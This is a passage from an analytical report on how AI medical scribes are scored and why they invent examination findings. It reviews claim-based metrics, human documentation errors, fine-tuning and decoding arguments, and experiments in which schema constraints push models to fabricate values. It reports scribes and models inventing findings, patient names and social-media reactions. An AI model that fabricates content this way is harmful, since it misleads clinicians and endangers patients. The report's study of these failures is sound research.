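*RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images of Indian outpatient prescriptions, avoids the first two problems by scoring different kinds of field separately. It measures the share of absent fields that the model leaves blank, which is 1 minus the invention rate, and how often the model attempts fields that are clearly legible and fields that are present but hard to read. A model that fills in the clear fields and leaves the hard ones blank is being selectively cautious, while one that leaves both blank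 is just unresponsive. A test of scribes could make the same split between findings that the doctor states clearly and findings that the microphone barely picked up.

### Scoring prose claim by claim

Much of a medical note is prose and has no fixed list of fields. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, deal with this by having a language model split each text into claims that state one fact each. An evaluator, usually another language model, then checks the claims in one text against the other text:

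claim recall = reference claims that the AI's note supports / all reference claims

claim precision = claims in the AI's note that the reference supports / all claims in the AI's note

This works much better than counting shared words. For examination sections, claim recall with GPT-4 as the evaluator correlated at 0.79 with medical experts' completeness scores, compared with 0.33 for ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. Xie and colleagues made this comparison only on pairs of notes that the two measures ranked differently, which exaggerates the gap.

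The reference in that study is a human-written note, and the experts also scored completeness against its claims. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 can match claims by meaning, but not that the human note was the right standard to score against. Given a reference note with ten normal findings, DocLens would give Model A full marks for both recall and precision. Only its citation scores use the source dialogue, by checking whether the lines a model cites support its statements.

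An evaluator can make the same unsupported inference as a scribe. In one DocLens example, the reference claim was that the abdomen had no masses or tenderness, but the AI's note mentioned only the lack of tenderness. Mistral, an open model used as the evaluator, accepted the whole claim on the grounds that no tenderness could indicate no masses. GPT-4 and the human experts rejected it. An evaluator that infers one normal finding from another will tend to miss invented normal findings.

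Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, kept the claim-by-claim method but replaced the reference note with the dialogue. Recall is the share of the dialogue's claims that the note supports, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the dialogue supports. They used these scores to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, its precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.65 on their main test set, so about 16% of the claims in its notes had no support in the dialogue. The notes also omitted 35% of the dialogue's claims, though some of those may not have belonged in a medical note.

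Even with the dialogue as the answer key, precision is a poor substitute for the invention rate. Suppose Model A's note contains its ten examination findings plus 46 well-supported claims about the history and plan. Then 50 of its 56 claims are supported, a precision of 89%, even though it invented a value for every examination field the dialogue didn't support. Adding more supported claims to the rest of the note would raise precision further. To calculate an invention rate, the scorer needs a list of the findings the model could have invented, which the template's headings can provide.

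The evaluator may also count a correctly marked blank as an error. If the software that splits the note turns "abdomen: not documented" into a claim, the evaluator may find nothing in the dialogue to support it. A scorer can avoid this by removing the marked blanks first and scoring them with the field-by-field table.

### Listing the facts that a note should contain

A good note leaves out much of the conversation, so a scorer has to decide which omissions matter. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to list the facts in a conversation, check which of them a summary left out, and write a list of possible diagnoses. GPT-4 then rates each fact's importance. The penalty is 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one, and 0.1 for any other.

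A second penalty protects evidence for unlikely diagnoses. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or refute a diagnosis through the same bodily mechanism, and a fact in a group of n facts gets a penalty of 1/n. One of four signs of inflammation gets 0.25, because the other three would still point a reader to the inflammation. A fact that is the only clue of its kind gets 1. The summary's score adds up the larger of the two penalties for each omitted fact:

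MED-OMIT score = Σ max(importance, 1/n)

If a fact belongs to several groups, the smallest group counts. For a patient with fatigue and dizziness, the penalty is 1 for leaving out low haemoglobin and 0.1 for leaving out a trip to Vermont's mountains. But the trip could become critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, so the weights depend on the possible diagnoses.

Three doctors checked a sample of 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 in 80% of cases on whether the summary had omitted the fact, and in 89.3% on how important the fact was. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance ratings and only had to change the ones they disagreed with.

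MED-OMIT also covers only the patient's history. Schumacher and colleagues cut each test conversation short to remove the examination findings, test results and diagnoses, so their study doesn't show whether the method would detect a missing examination finding. The score doesn't penalize inventions, so a note that recorded every fact and added six false ones would get a perfect score.

Importance ratings are unstable. In the study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues had two leading models rate the importance of the same details, and the models agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66. The second comparison used a different pair of models and more items, so the rubric may not explain all of the increase.

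The same study also found that 32% of the facts the team located in its corrected notes appeared in more than one place, which complicates counting omissions. Suppose a draft leaves "tonsils red" out of the examination section but mentions inflamed tonsils in the assessment. A scorer who checks each field separately will count an omission, while one who searches the whole note for the fact will not. Either rule is defensible, but two products' omission rates are comparable only if the scorer used the same rule for both.

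### Which inferences count as support

All of these scores depend on what counts as a source "supporting" a statement. Bhavik Vachhani, Sai Chiranthan and two colleagues at the vendor Augnito argue that most scoring is too literal. They ran two scorings of AI-written notes for the same 100 visits. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% with a literal judge (a language model) and 9.1% with a lenient one, which also had reference data on medical terms and drug names, and instructions to accept standard summary phrases. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

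Many of the claims the literal judge flagged were obviously fine. It flagged "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Other flagged claims involved medical reasoning. One patient had burning stomach pain after six months of daily ibuprofen, and the doctor ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers. The note listed peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor had never named. The Augnito team argues that a note without this kind of reasoning would be incomplete, and that penalising it would train models to leave it out.

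The lenient judge must still flag a drug or dose with no basis in the transcript, a diagnosis that the symptoms don't suggest, a procedure or test that nobody mentioned, and anything that contradicts what was said.

In their census, Fox and colleagues reply that neither standard is more correct than the other, and that a rate can be interpreted only alongside the instructions that produced it. The closeness of 9.1% to 10.4% doesn't settle the matter, because the judge and the human annotators could flag different claims and still have similar averages.

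A sample note in the Augnito paper shows how leniency can go wrong. The lenient judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The same note records 15 pack-years of smoking, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years.

Fox and colleagues take a middle position in the instructions for a judge they use commercially. If the doctor said "lungs clear", the note may expand this into "no wheezes, rales, or rhonchi", the usual list of abnormal breath sounds. This adds detail, but only to a result the doctor reported. The instructions are looser about symptoms. They allow a stock list such as "denies fevers, chills, weight changes" if the clinician asked about the patient's general health, so a note could record that a patient denied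 chills when nobody had asked about them.

### Whether "abdomen soft" can be an inference

The answer depends on what the transcript contains.

| In the transcript | Is "abdomen soft" supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor presses on the abdomen and says "no guarding, no rigidity" | Yes | Both terms describe tense abdominal muscles |
| The doctor says "your tummy feels fine" | Yes, if the scorer allows standard expansions | The doctor reported a normal result |
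| The doctor says "let me press on your tummy" and gives no result | No | There was an examination, but its result is unknown |
| The patient says they have no stomach pain | No | This is a symptom report, not an examination |
| Nothing about the abdomen | No | There is no evidence of an examination |
| The visit is a telephone call | No, and the source contradicts it | Nobody could have touched the patient |

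The first row is from the Augnito sample transcript. Guarding and rigidity are forms of muscle tension, so an abdomen with neither is soft in the usual clinical sense. But that patient's upper abdomen was tender. Each finding in a stock phrase needs its own support, because "soft, non-tender" would have been half wrong here.

The fourth and fifth rows are the difficult ones, because a doctor could reasonably guess that the abdomen was soft and would usually be right. The same is true of many diagnoses that the lenient standard accepts. But readers understand a diagnosis as a conclusion, and they can compare it with the symptoms and findings elsewhere in the note. They understand "abdomen soft" as one of those findings, meaning that somebody pressed on the abdomen and felt no tension. A transcript that would be the same whether or not anybody had touched the patient can't support that statement,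 however likely it is to be true.

The Augnito rules don't clearly prohibit "abdomen soft". Pressing on the abdomen is arguably a procedure that nobody mentioned, which the judge must flag. But the judge must also accept reasonable inferences and standard summaries, and the phrase could pass as either, much as "in no acute distress" did.

A scorer could close this gap by adding a rule that an examination finding counts as supported only if the source contains a result from that examination. The rule would still allow most of what the Augnito team wants to protect. Their paper lists five inferences that the literal judge flagged and the lenient one accepted. Four concern the diagnosis or the plan, and the fifth, "alert, in no acute distress", is an examination finding. A scorer can therefore accept clinical reasoning in the assessment and plan, apply the stricter rule to the examination, and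 publish a separate rate for each.

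## What human-written notes teach a model

Many notes written by people would also break the rule that an examination finding needs a result in the source. Doctors record examinations they did without describing them aloud, and sometimes examinations they did not do at all. Fine-tuning a scribe on such notes trains it to write findings that the transcript does not support.

### What emergency doctors recorded and what observers saw

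Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, followed nine emergency doctors in specialist training through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. Observers stood in the room with a checklist and marked each examination manoeuvre as the doctor performed it. The researchers then compared the checklists with the signed notes. Twelve doctors originally took part, thinking it was a time-and-motion study, but three withdrew their data after learning its real purpose.

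The researchers counted a body system only if the note implied an action that an observer could see. They counted "lungs clear to auscultation", which means that the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored". The notes documented 1,429 systems by this standard, and observers had seen the doctor examine 760 of them, or 53.2%. The median was eight documented systems per note and 5.5 confirmed by observers.

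The notes were less reliable about the questions doctors asked. In a review of systems, the doctor asks about symptoms in one part of the body after another. Audio recordings supported only 38.5% of the systems that the notes listed as reviewed. Much of the mismatch came from a statement, found in 97 of 177 notes, that all other systems were negative. Berdahl and colleagues counted it as a claim to have reviewed all 14 systems. When they ignored it, the supported share rose to 54.2%.

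The unconfirmed examinations followed a pattern. This table gives the share of documented examinations that no observer saw, by the patient's complaint and the part of the body:

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 (0%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
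| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

Of the 101 recorded examinations that matched the patient's complaint, 7 (7%) were unsubstantiated, compared with 75 of the 155 (48%) that did not match. Some of the subgroups are tiny, but the overall difference is large. These doctors nearly always pressed on a sore abdomen before describing it. They tended to fill in the parts of the examination they had least reason to do, without doing them, such as the ears of a patient with stomach pain.

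The true share of examinations that took place is probably somewhat higher than 53.2%. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a manoeuvre that a doctor would recognise, and a doctor may have gone back to a patient with no observer present. Still, when two observers watched the same examination, they agreed 96.8% of the time. All nine doctors came from one training programme, so the 53.2% figure may not hold elsewhere.

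Human scribes helped with nearly every note at one hospital and with none at the other, but they made no visible difference. Observers confirmed 53.6% of documented systems in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one. The study was too small to detect a modest effect.

When training a model, what matters is the share of examinations with support in a transcript. That share would be lower than 53.2%, because some of the 760 confirmed examinations must have happened without anyone mentioning the result.

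### Notes compared with recordings

In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to secretly record visits with 36 physicians. The 105 resulting notes contained 181 findings that the recordings did not support and left out 455 that should have been there. Nine in ten notes had at least one error. Because the researchers checked the notes against audio, some of the 181 may be examinations that the physician did in silence.

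In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared each note with a word-for-word transcript of the visit, which is the comparison closest to the one a model faces in training. They studied 49 visits to 11 clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that were not in the transcript. The reviewers counted only things they expected to find in a transcript, so old history carried over from the record does not explain all of these cases. The same notes left out most of the issues that patients raised.

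That second fault is the more common one in human notes. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds in Australia, where a junior doctor usually writes while a senior one talks. Of 1,230 points important enough to affect the patient's progress, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, got 4.1% wrong and left out 28.3%. This method starts from what people said, so it can't catch a line with no basis in the conversation. It did catch stock phrases that contradicted the patient, such as "Denies nausea or vomiting" in the note of a patient who had said she still felt nauseous.

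Accuracy also varied widely between writers, from 35.5% for the least accurate junior doctor to 88.9% for the most accurate. A model trained on pooled notes learns to imitate a mixture of such writers.

Some older evidence suggests that clinicians rarely record certain kinds of care they didn't give. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, collected studies that checked medical records against observation or recordings. In one of them, when a clinician gave no advice about smoking, the record correctly mentioned none in 99% of cases. The figure was 100% for alcohol counselling and 93% for blood pressure. These percentages are based on things that did not happen, while Berdahl and colleagues started from things that a note claimed, so they don't conflict with the emergency-department result. The review also suggests that clinicians falsely record some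 items far more often than others, since in one study the figure for individual items ranged from 9% to 100%.

### Templates, copied text and billing rules

A doctor who writes nothing about the ears leaves a gap in a paper note, but an electronic template may already have supplied a finding. In the Veterans Affairs system that Michael Weiner and colleagues studied, a clinician can pick a template that inserts generic text, including physical-examination findings, and one template can fill a whole note. Those findings stay in the note unless the clinician deletes them.

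The best evidence that the electronic format matters comes from a Michigan hospital that switched from paper in 2012. *Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes* (Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues, 2017) found more inaccuracies in the electronic notes and more omissions in the paper ones. According to the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare, the researchers chose 500 notes on patients with one of five conditions whose physical signs don't vary, such as an amputated leg or a breathing tube. This let them identify errors without having been in the room, since a note describing two normal legs on an amputee is wrong whether or not anyone examined the patient.

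| | Paper notes | Electronic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finding omitted | 41.2% | 17.6% |
| Finding inaccurate | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| Finding accurate | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Omissions fell by about 24 percentage points and inaccuracies rose by 20, so accuracy barely changed. In effect, most of the former gaps became wrong findings in the electronic notes. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the switch changed more than the templates and the hospital was new to the system. According to the abstract of Yadav and colleagues' paper, senior physicians also had more inaccuracies than doctors in training (17.3% against 5.3%), which is a reason to doubt that the trainees in the emergency-department study were unusually careless.

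Nobody has firmly established that templates are to blame for unconfirmed text in notes. Berdahl and colleagues could not measure how much of it came from templates, tick boxes or pasting, and Michael Weiner's team calls templates only a likely contributor. Copying makes any such error more frequent, whatever its origin. The American Academy of Ophthalmology warns its members that pasting can turn one mistake into a cascade of them. If those notes become training data, the same false line will appear in the data many times.

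Clinicians have a financial reason to leave the extra text in. In 1995 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to tie payment to documentation, and its rules defined which body systems counted. In Saul Weiner and colleagues' study, the note justified a higher billing level than the recording in 21 visits and a lower one in only 4. Forty notes reached the second-highest level for an office visit, but only 23 recordings supported that level. These differences don't show that doctors left the text in on purpose, because forgetting to delete template text leads to the same bill.

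Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to find out whether local billing pressure changed how doctors documented. Each doctor behaved much the same at both, which suggests personal habit more than hospital policy. By then, Medicare had announced looser documentation requirements for office visits starting in 2021. Any training set that includes notes from before that date would still contain the older style.

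### How a common line becomes a fixed habit

Fine-tuning reduces a quantity called the loss. For each token of the human-written reference note, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is small when that probability is high and very large when the probability is near zero.

Take 100 training visits in which the transcript has nothing about the ears. Suppose that 60 of the human notes contain "ears normal" and 40 have no line about the ears. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Suppose also that nothing else in the transcripts separates the 60 from the 40. If the model gives "ears normal" a probability q, and we treat the line as a single unit, its average loss on these visits is

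L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6. The loss is 0.67 there, 0.98 at q = 0.9, and 1.42 at q = 0.1, where the model assigns probability 0.9 to no line. A model that never wrote an unsupported ear finding would need q = 0, where the loss is infinite. Better optimisation or more notes of the same kind would only bring q closer to 0.6.

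So far the model has accurately learned how often doctors write "ears normal". The habit of always writing it appears when the software turns probabilities into text. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, it writes "ears normal" in all 100 notes because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, even though the doctors wrote it in only 60.

| Human notes with "ears normal", of 100 | Probability the model learns | AI notes with the line, picking the likeliest | AI notes with the line, sampling at random |
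|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |

Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would reproduce the doctors' rate, but the lines would appear in patients' notes at random. Developers can also choose something in between by lowering a setting called temperature below 1, which favours the likelier options. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

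A model may write a line that most notes don't have. Suppose that out of 100 notes, 40 have "ears normal", 35 have no ear line and 25 have "ears not examined". A model that picks the likeliest continuation will write "ears normal" every time, because it is the most common single choice.

A model can learn to record examinations that never took place even from notes that are true. Among the patients with abdominal complaints, observers confirmed 52 of the 55 documented abdominal examinations. Suppose that in many such visits the doctor pressed on the abdomen, found it soft, said nothing and wrote "abdomen soft" afterwards. Each of those notes is true, but it pairs a silent transcript with a normal finding, and the loss is computed the same way as for a fabricated ear examination. The doctor wrote the line because of what they felt, whereas the model can learn only that the line usually follows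 when a patient has stomach pain and the transcript contains no abdominal finding. It will therefore write "abdomen soft" even when nobody examined the patient's abdomen.

Honest notes could therefore teach the more dangerous habit, because they contain confident normal findings for the part of the body that the patient came about. Besides correcting doctors' false entries, the developer would have to deal with true ones that the transcript doesn't support.

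The emergency-department figures can't directly replace the 60 in this example because they give the share of documented examinations that did not happen. The derivation depends on how often a note contains a normal finding when the transcript has none. A developer with paired transcripts and notes could count that for each field.

### Errors in public reference notes

Vendors' training notes are private, but researchers publish some collections of visits with matching notes. In their study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues checked the notes in two of these collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. ACI-Bench contains simulated American visits and has an official training portion. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare each note with its transcript and instructed it not to penalise valid paraphrase. The model graded discrepancies as material if they could change how someone understood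 or managed the patient.

All 98 usable notes had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

| Kind of material discrepancy | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Fact recorded wrongly | 139 | 57 |
| Statement with no support | 60 | 42 |
| Doubt turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |
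| Total | 566 | 320 |

More than half of the discrepancies in each set are missing facts. Unsupported statements, which would include normal findings entered by default, average about one per note. In the last group, the note presents as certain something the doctor hedged. One doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note gives a contusion as the definite diagnosis.

The finding that every note failed is limited evidence. A single model audited the notes under a strict standard, and the previous sections showed how much the standard can affect such a count. PriMock57's notes are short summaries by design, so a sensible clinician might defend many of the omissions. The audit also doesn't separate examination findings from other content.

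Including minor discrepancies changes the comparison slightly. ACI-Bench then has 193 unsupported statements, or 4.3 per note, against 2.9 per note in PriMock57. This difference is weak evidence that American billing rules encourage extra text, because longer notes have more room for unsupported statements of every kind.

Fine-tuning on these notes would give a model more examples of omission than of invention, as would fine-tuning on the notes in the covert recordings or on the surgical ward rounds. If AI scribes do learn these errors from human notes, their drafts should contain more omissions than inventions, and in Biro's scripted visits they did. But omissions would probably be common whatever the training data, because a summary of any conversation leaves out most of it.

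### Whether this explains what scribes invent

There is good evidence that human notes contain many findings a transcript could not support, and that a model trained to imitate those notes will learn to produce such findings. We can only infer that commercial scribes learned the habit this way, because vendors don't publish their training data. Palm and colleagues, for example, disclose that Suki's scribe uses fine-tuned language models, but they don't describe what the developers tuned them on.

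Doctors' default normals only loosely explain some of what scribes invent. The examinations in the telephone census were mostly patients' own accounts rewritten as findings. A model would not learn to rewrite accounts this way directly from default normals, but it might from ordinary face-to-face notes. When a patient in the room describes a rash, the doctor usually looks at it, so the note records the rash under both history and examination. A model that learned this pairing would carry it over to a telephone call, where the examination entry is false. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown it for these products.

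Invented names are another test of whether scribes copy human fabrications. Fox and colleagues verified 93 findings, representing about 49 distinct errors, in which a scribe supplied a name or sex that the consultation did not support. In one, a patient who introduced himself as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman". Doctors don't make up their patients' names, so the scribes can't be copying a human fabrication. They could instead be learning from a mismatch between notes and conversations. A real note has the patient's name even when nobody says it aloud, because the doctor can read it off the record, and a model trained on such notes learns that a name belongs there. Invented calendar dates could arise in the same way.

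But a general-purpose model that was never trained on private medical notes might do the same thing if its instructions required a name. The template and its required fields could also explain every error in this group, as could any sample notes in the model's general training text. Instructions and workflow clearly matter, since results varied widely across Asgari and colleagues' experiments.

The differences between products are also evidence against any simple version of this explanation. Scribe A had none of the verified telephone examinations and none of the 44 findings about invented dates, while Scribes B and C had both. But all 53 findings about notes that left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated came from Scribe A. Its developers may have used different notes, or used similar notes and suppressed the inventions with instructions. Scribe A also worked from transcripts, while the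 other two worked from audio. An outsider can't tell which of these factors explain the differences.

If people who had never met the patient wrote the training notes from recordings, the notes would no longer include lines that come from memory of the visit, but they may still include lines written out of convention. Physicians worked this way in Palm and colleagues' comparison, and reviewers still flagged hallucinations in a fifth of their notes.

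A developer could settle much of this by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same transcripts, varying only how many of the notes contain an unsupported "ears normal", for example 20, 40, 60 or 80 in every 100. Each copy would then follow identical instructions to write notes for new visits with no mention of the ears. If human notes are the cause, the invention rate should rise with the share of training notes that contain the line. If the software also always picks the most likely continuation, the rate should jump once the line becomes the most common choice. If templates or general training are the cause, the copies should invent the finding at similar rates. The simplest version of the test would remove the unsupported lines altogether.

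Vendors could run a cheaper check on data they already hold, by counting how often each normal finding appears without support in their training notes and comparing that with how often their scribe adds it without support. If scribes were trained on notes by doctors like the nine in the emergency-department table, their default normal findings should appear most often for parts of the body unrelated to the complaint. Outsiders could test this prediction without access to any training data by putting an observer in the room, as Berdahl and colleagues did, and comparing the observer's checklist with the scribe's draft.

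## How a form pushes a model to invent a value

If the output format has no place for a blank, a model can enter "normal" for an examination that nobody did, even when its training has made "not examined" the more likely entry. The format is therefore a possible cause of invented findings, separate from the training notes, and a developer can change it without retraining the model.

Developers impose strict formats so that other software can read a model's output. They write a schema, which lists the fields of a JSON output and the kinds of value each field may hold. If the schema marks a field as required, an output without that field is invalid. In its developer guide *Structured outputs*, OpenAI promises that outputs will always fit the schema, so developers need not worry about the model "omitting a required key". Anthropic's strict mode gives a similar guarantee. Without strict mode,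 Claude occasionally leaves out a required field, according to the documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models.

A missing field in a clinical form would leave an unmarked gap. A strict format fills that gap with a value, whether or not the source contains one. *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a field that the developer wanted only in some outputs but that appeared in all of them once the schema required it. The suggested workaround was to let the field accept null as an escape value.

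### How blocking "not examined" produces "normal"

A schema can affect a model in two ways. As text in the prompt, it makes some continuations more probable, but the model can still write something else. Constrained decoding makes everything else impossible. Before the software picks each token, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

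q(token) = p(token) / α

Here p is the model's probability for a permitted token, q is that probability after rescaling, and α is the total probability of all the permitted tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls α the feasible mass. The format changes little when α is close to 1, but it replaces most of what the model would have written when α is small.

Suppose the transcript has nothing about the abdomen, and the form accepts only "normal" or "abnormal". The probabilities below are illustrative, and each entry counts as a single token.

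| Entry | Model's probability | Probability after blocking "not examined" |
|---|---|---|
| Not examined | 0.90 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Abnormal | 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20 |

The feasible mass is 0.10, so both surviving entries become ten times as probable. Without the constraint, software that always picks the likeliest token would write "not examined" in every such note. With the constraint, it writes "normal" in every one. The finished form doesn't show that the model gave 0.90 probability to entries the form excludes. Even the rescaled probabilities show 80% for "normal", although the model gave it 8%. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) says guarantees of this kind concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

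Entries that take several tokens are distorted further, because the software checks only whether the text so far can still become valid. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with a model that gives equal probability to every string of three binary digits, and a format that requires exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should get a probability of 1/3. But the model starts with 1 half the time, and after that only 100 is valid. So 100 gets 1/2, and the other two get 1/4 each.

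In an examination form, the same flaw could reverse a finding. Suppose the permitted entries are "tender" and "not tender", and the model gives 0.90 to "not examined", 0.09 to "tender" and 0.01 to "not tender". "Tender" is nine times as probable as "not tender". But "not" is a valid first word with a probability of 0.91, nearly all of it from "not examined". After "not", the software blocks "examined" and allows only "tender". The form therefore reads "not tender" 91% of the time, whereas rescaling the probabilities of the two permitted entries would have given 10%. Whether this happens in a real form depends on how its options are worded and split into tokens, and nobody has shown it in a scribe.

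### One unanswerable question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, kept a question fixed and changed only the format of the answer. The source was a social-media post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could tell from the counts. It answered in one of three formats:

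- two to four sentences of prose
- a JSON form in which every field accepted an escape value, either "insufficient evidence" or null
- a JSON form with required fields and no escape value, in which the model had to pick a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote

Thirteen models took the test in July 2026, nine of them open-weight and four of them commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Code scored the forms by checking whether the fields held concrete values. An LLM judge scored the prose, and a second judge from a different model family agreed with it 93% of the time. Nearly every figure in the table comes from 40 trials.

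| Model | Invented a reaction in prose | With escape values | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused every time) |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
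| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 3B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction every time with required fields. That count overstates the form's effect, because the nine open-weight models already invented one in 91% of their prose answers on average, so the form could raise their rate only a little. The effect is clear in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials in prose, in none with escape values, and in all 40 with required fields. In one example it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen.

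Usman repeated the test on 20 customer-support tickets that listed details such as priority and earlier contacts, but had no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 invented something in all 20 forms with required fields, but nothing when it wrote prose or when the form offered escape values. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

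How often GPT-5.5 invented a value on those tickets varied sharply by field. It picked a sentiment from the closed list in all 20 forms, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of the 20, and it never invented the customer quote, writing "no quote available" instead. A closed list has no room for such a disclaimer, unlike a text field. For a scribe recording an abdominal exam, a menu of "normal" and "abnormal" would therefore be more dangerous than a free-text line.

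The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the field type, though. Making up a customer's exact words is more blatant than guessing the customer's mood, so GPT-5.5 might have avoided it in any format. A cleaner test would be to ask for the mood once from a closed list and once as free text.

### Refusals, escape values and instructions

Two of the Claude models had low figures under required fields because they refused to fill in the form. Haiku answered all 40 posts with a prose explanation of why it could not do so honestly, and Opus refused 39 of 53. These answers are truthful, but software that expects JSON treats them as failures. On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason, which a program could at least read. On the social posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both inventions and broken forms.

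Constrained decoding would have blocked these refusals. Usman applied it to five of the open-weight models, with and without escape values in the schema. The models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials without escape values, and in 100% of trials with them. Across 203 outputs, the models never used the escape value in the fields for sentiment, themes and a representative reaction. They used it 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was.

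An escape value mainly gives a model a place to put an answer it would otherwise have given in prose. GPT-5.5 and Opus, which said in prose that they had no evidence, used the escape value nearly every time. Usman thinks the five models that invented reactions can produce the value but "decline to spend it where it costs them an answer". The counts don't show such a choice, because the same five models had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, where nothing kept them from writing that there were no replies to read.

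The escape value could have been almost as probable as the value written and still have a count of zero, because software that always picks the most likely token never writes the second most likely one. The alternatives to the escape value may also have been less probable in the controversy field, since ordinary text labels sentiment as positive or negative far more often than it grades controversy. Recording the escape value's probability in each field would help to separate these explanations.

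Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. When the form had required fields, this instruction took Phi-4 from inventing a reaction every time to returning a form full of nulls, which shows that it could leave blanks. Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction. The other four, including GPT-5.5, kept inventing reactions, although in an earlier version of the task the instruction had cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%.

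The format therefore overrode the instruction in four of six models, but each model had only 10 trials. A model that invented a reaction in all 10 could have a true invention rate as low as 72% (95% confidence interval). The instruction clearly didn't solve the problem for those four models, but it might have helped a little.

*PhantomFill* has other weaknesses as evidence about scribes. It has a single author, the posts and tickets are synthetic, and newer models have replaced the four commercial ones. Usman reached those four through the companies' command-line tools, which may add instructions. Usman argues that such instructions could only have weakened the effect, but instructions written for a coding tool might also push a model to complete the form. Sonnet invented a reaction to 90% of the posts when fields were required but refused all 20 tickets, so a model's rate on social posts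 may not apply to an abdominal exam. Usman expects the same effect in medical records but did not test them.

### Lists that must have a minimum length

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the newest commercial models. The closest follow-up, *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), used real documents and registered its plan before the main experiment. It tested eight open-weight models, most of them newer or larger than those in *PhantomFill*. The models extracted lists, such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report, from 558 documents. The schema sometimes required a minimum number of entries, and some documents contained fewer.

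One email contained a single request, which asked how much of a colleague's time went on certain matters. When Qwen3.5-9B had to list at least three requests, it listed that one, a sentence acknowledging that the answer would be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan".

Some conditions only showed the schema's minimum number of entries in the prompt, and others also enforced it with constrained decoding, so the experiment separates the effect of showing the minimum from the effect of enforcing it. The table gives the share of outputs with too many entries.

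| Condition | Documents with no true item, minimum of 1 | Documents with too few items, minimum of 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 42.3% | 55.4% |
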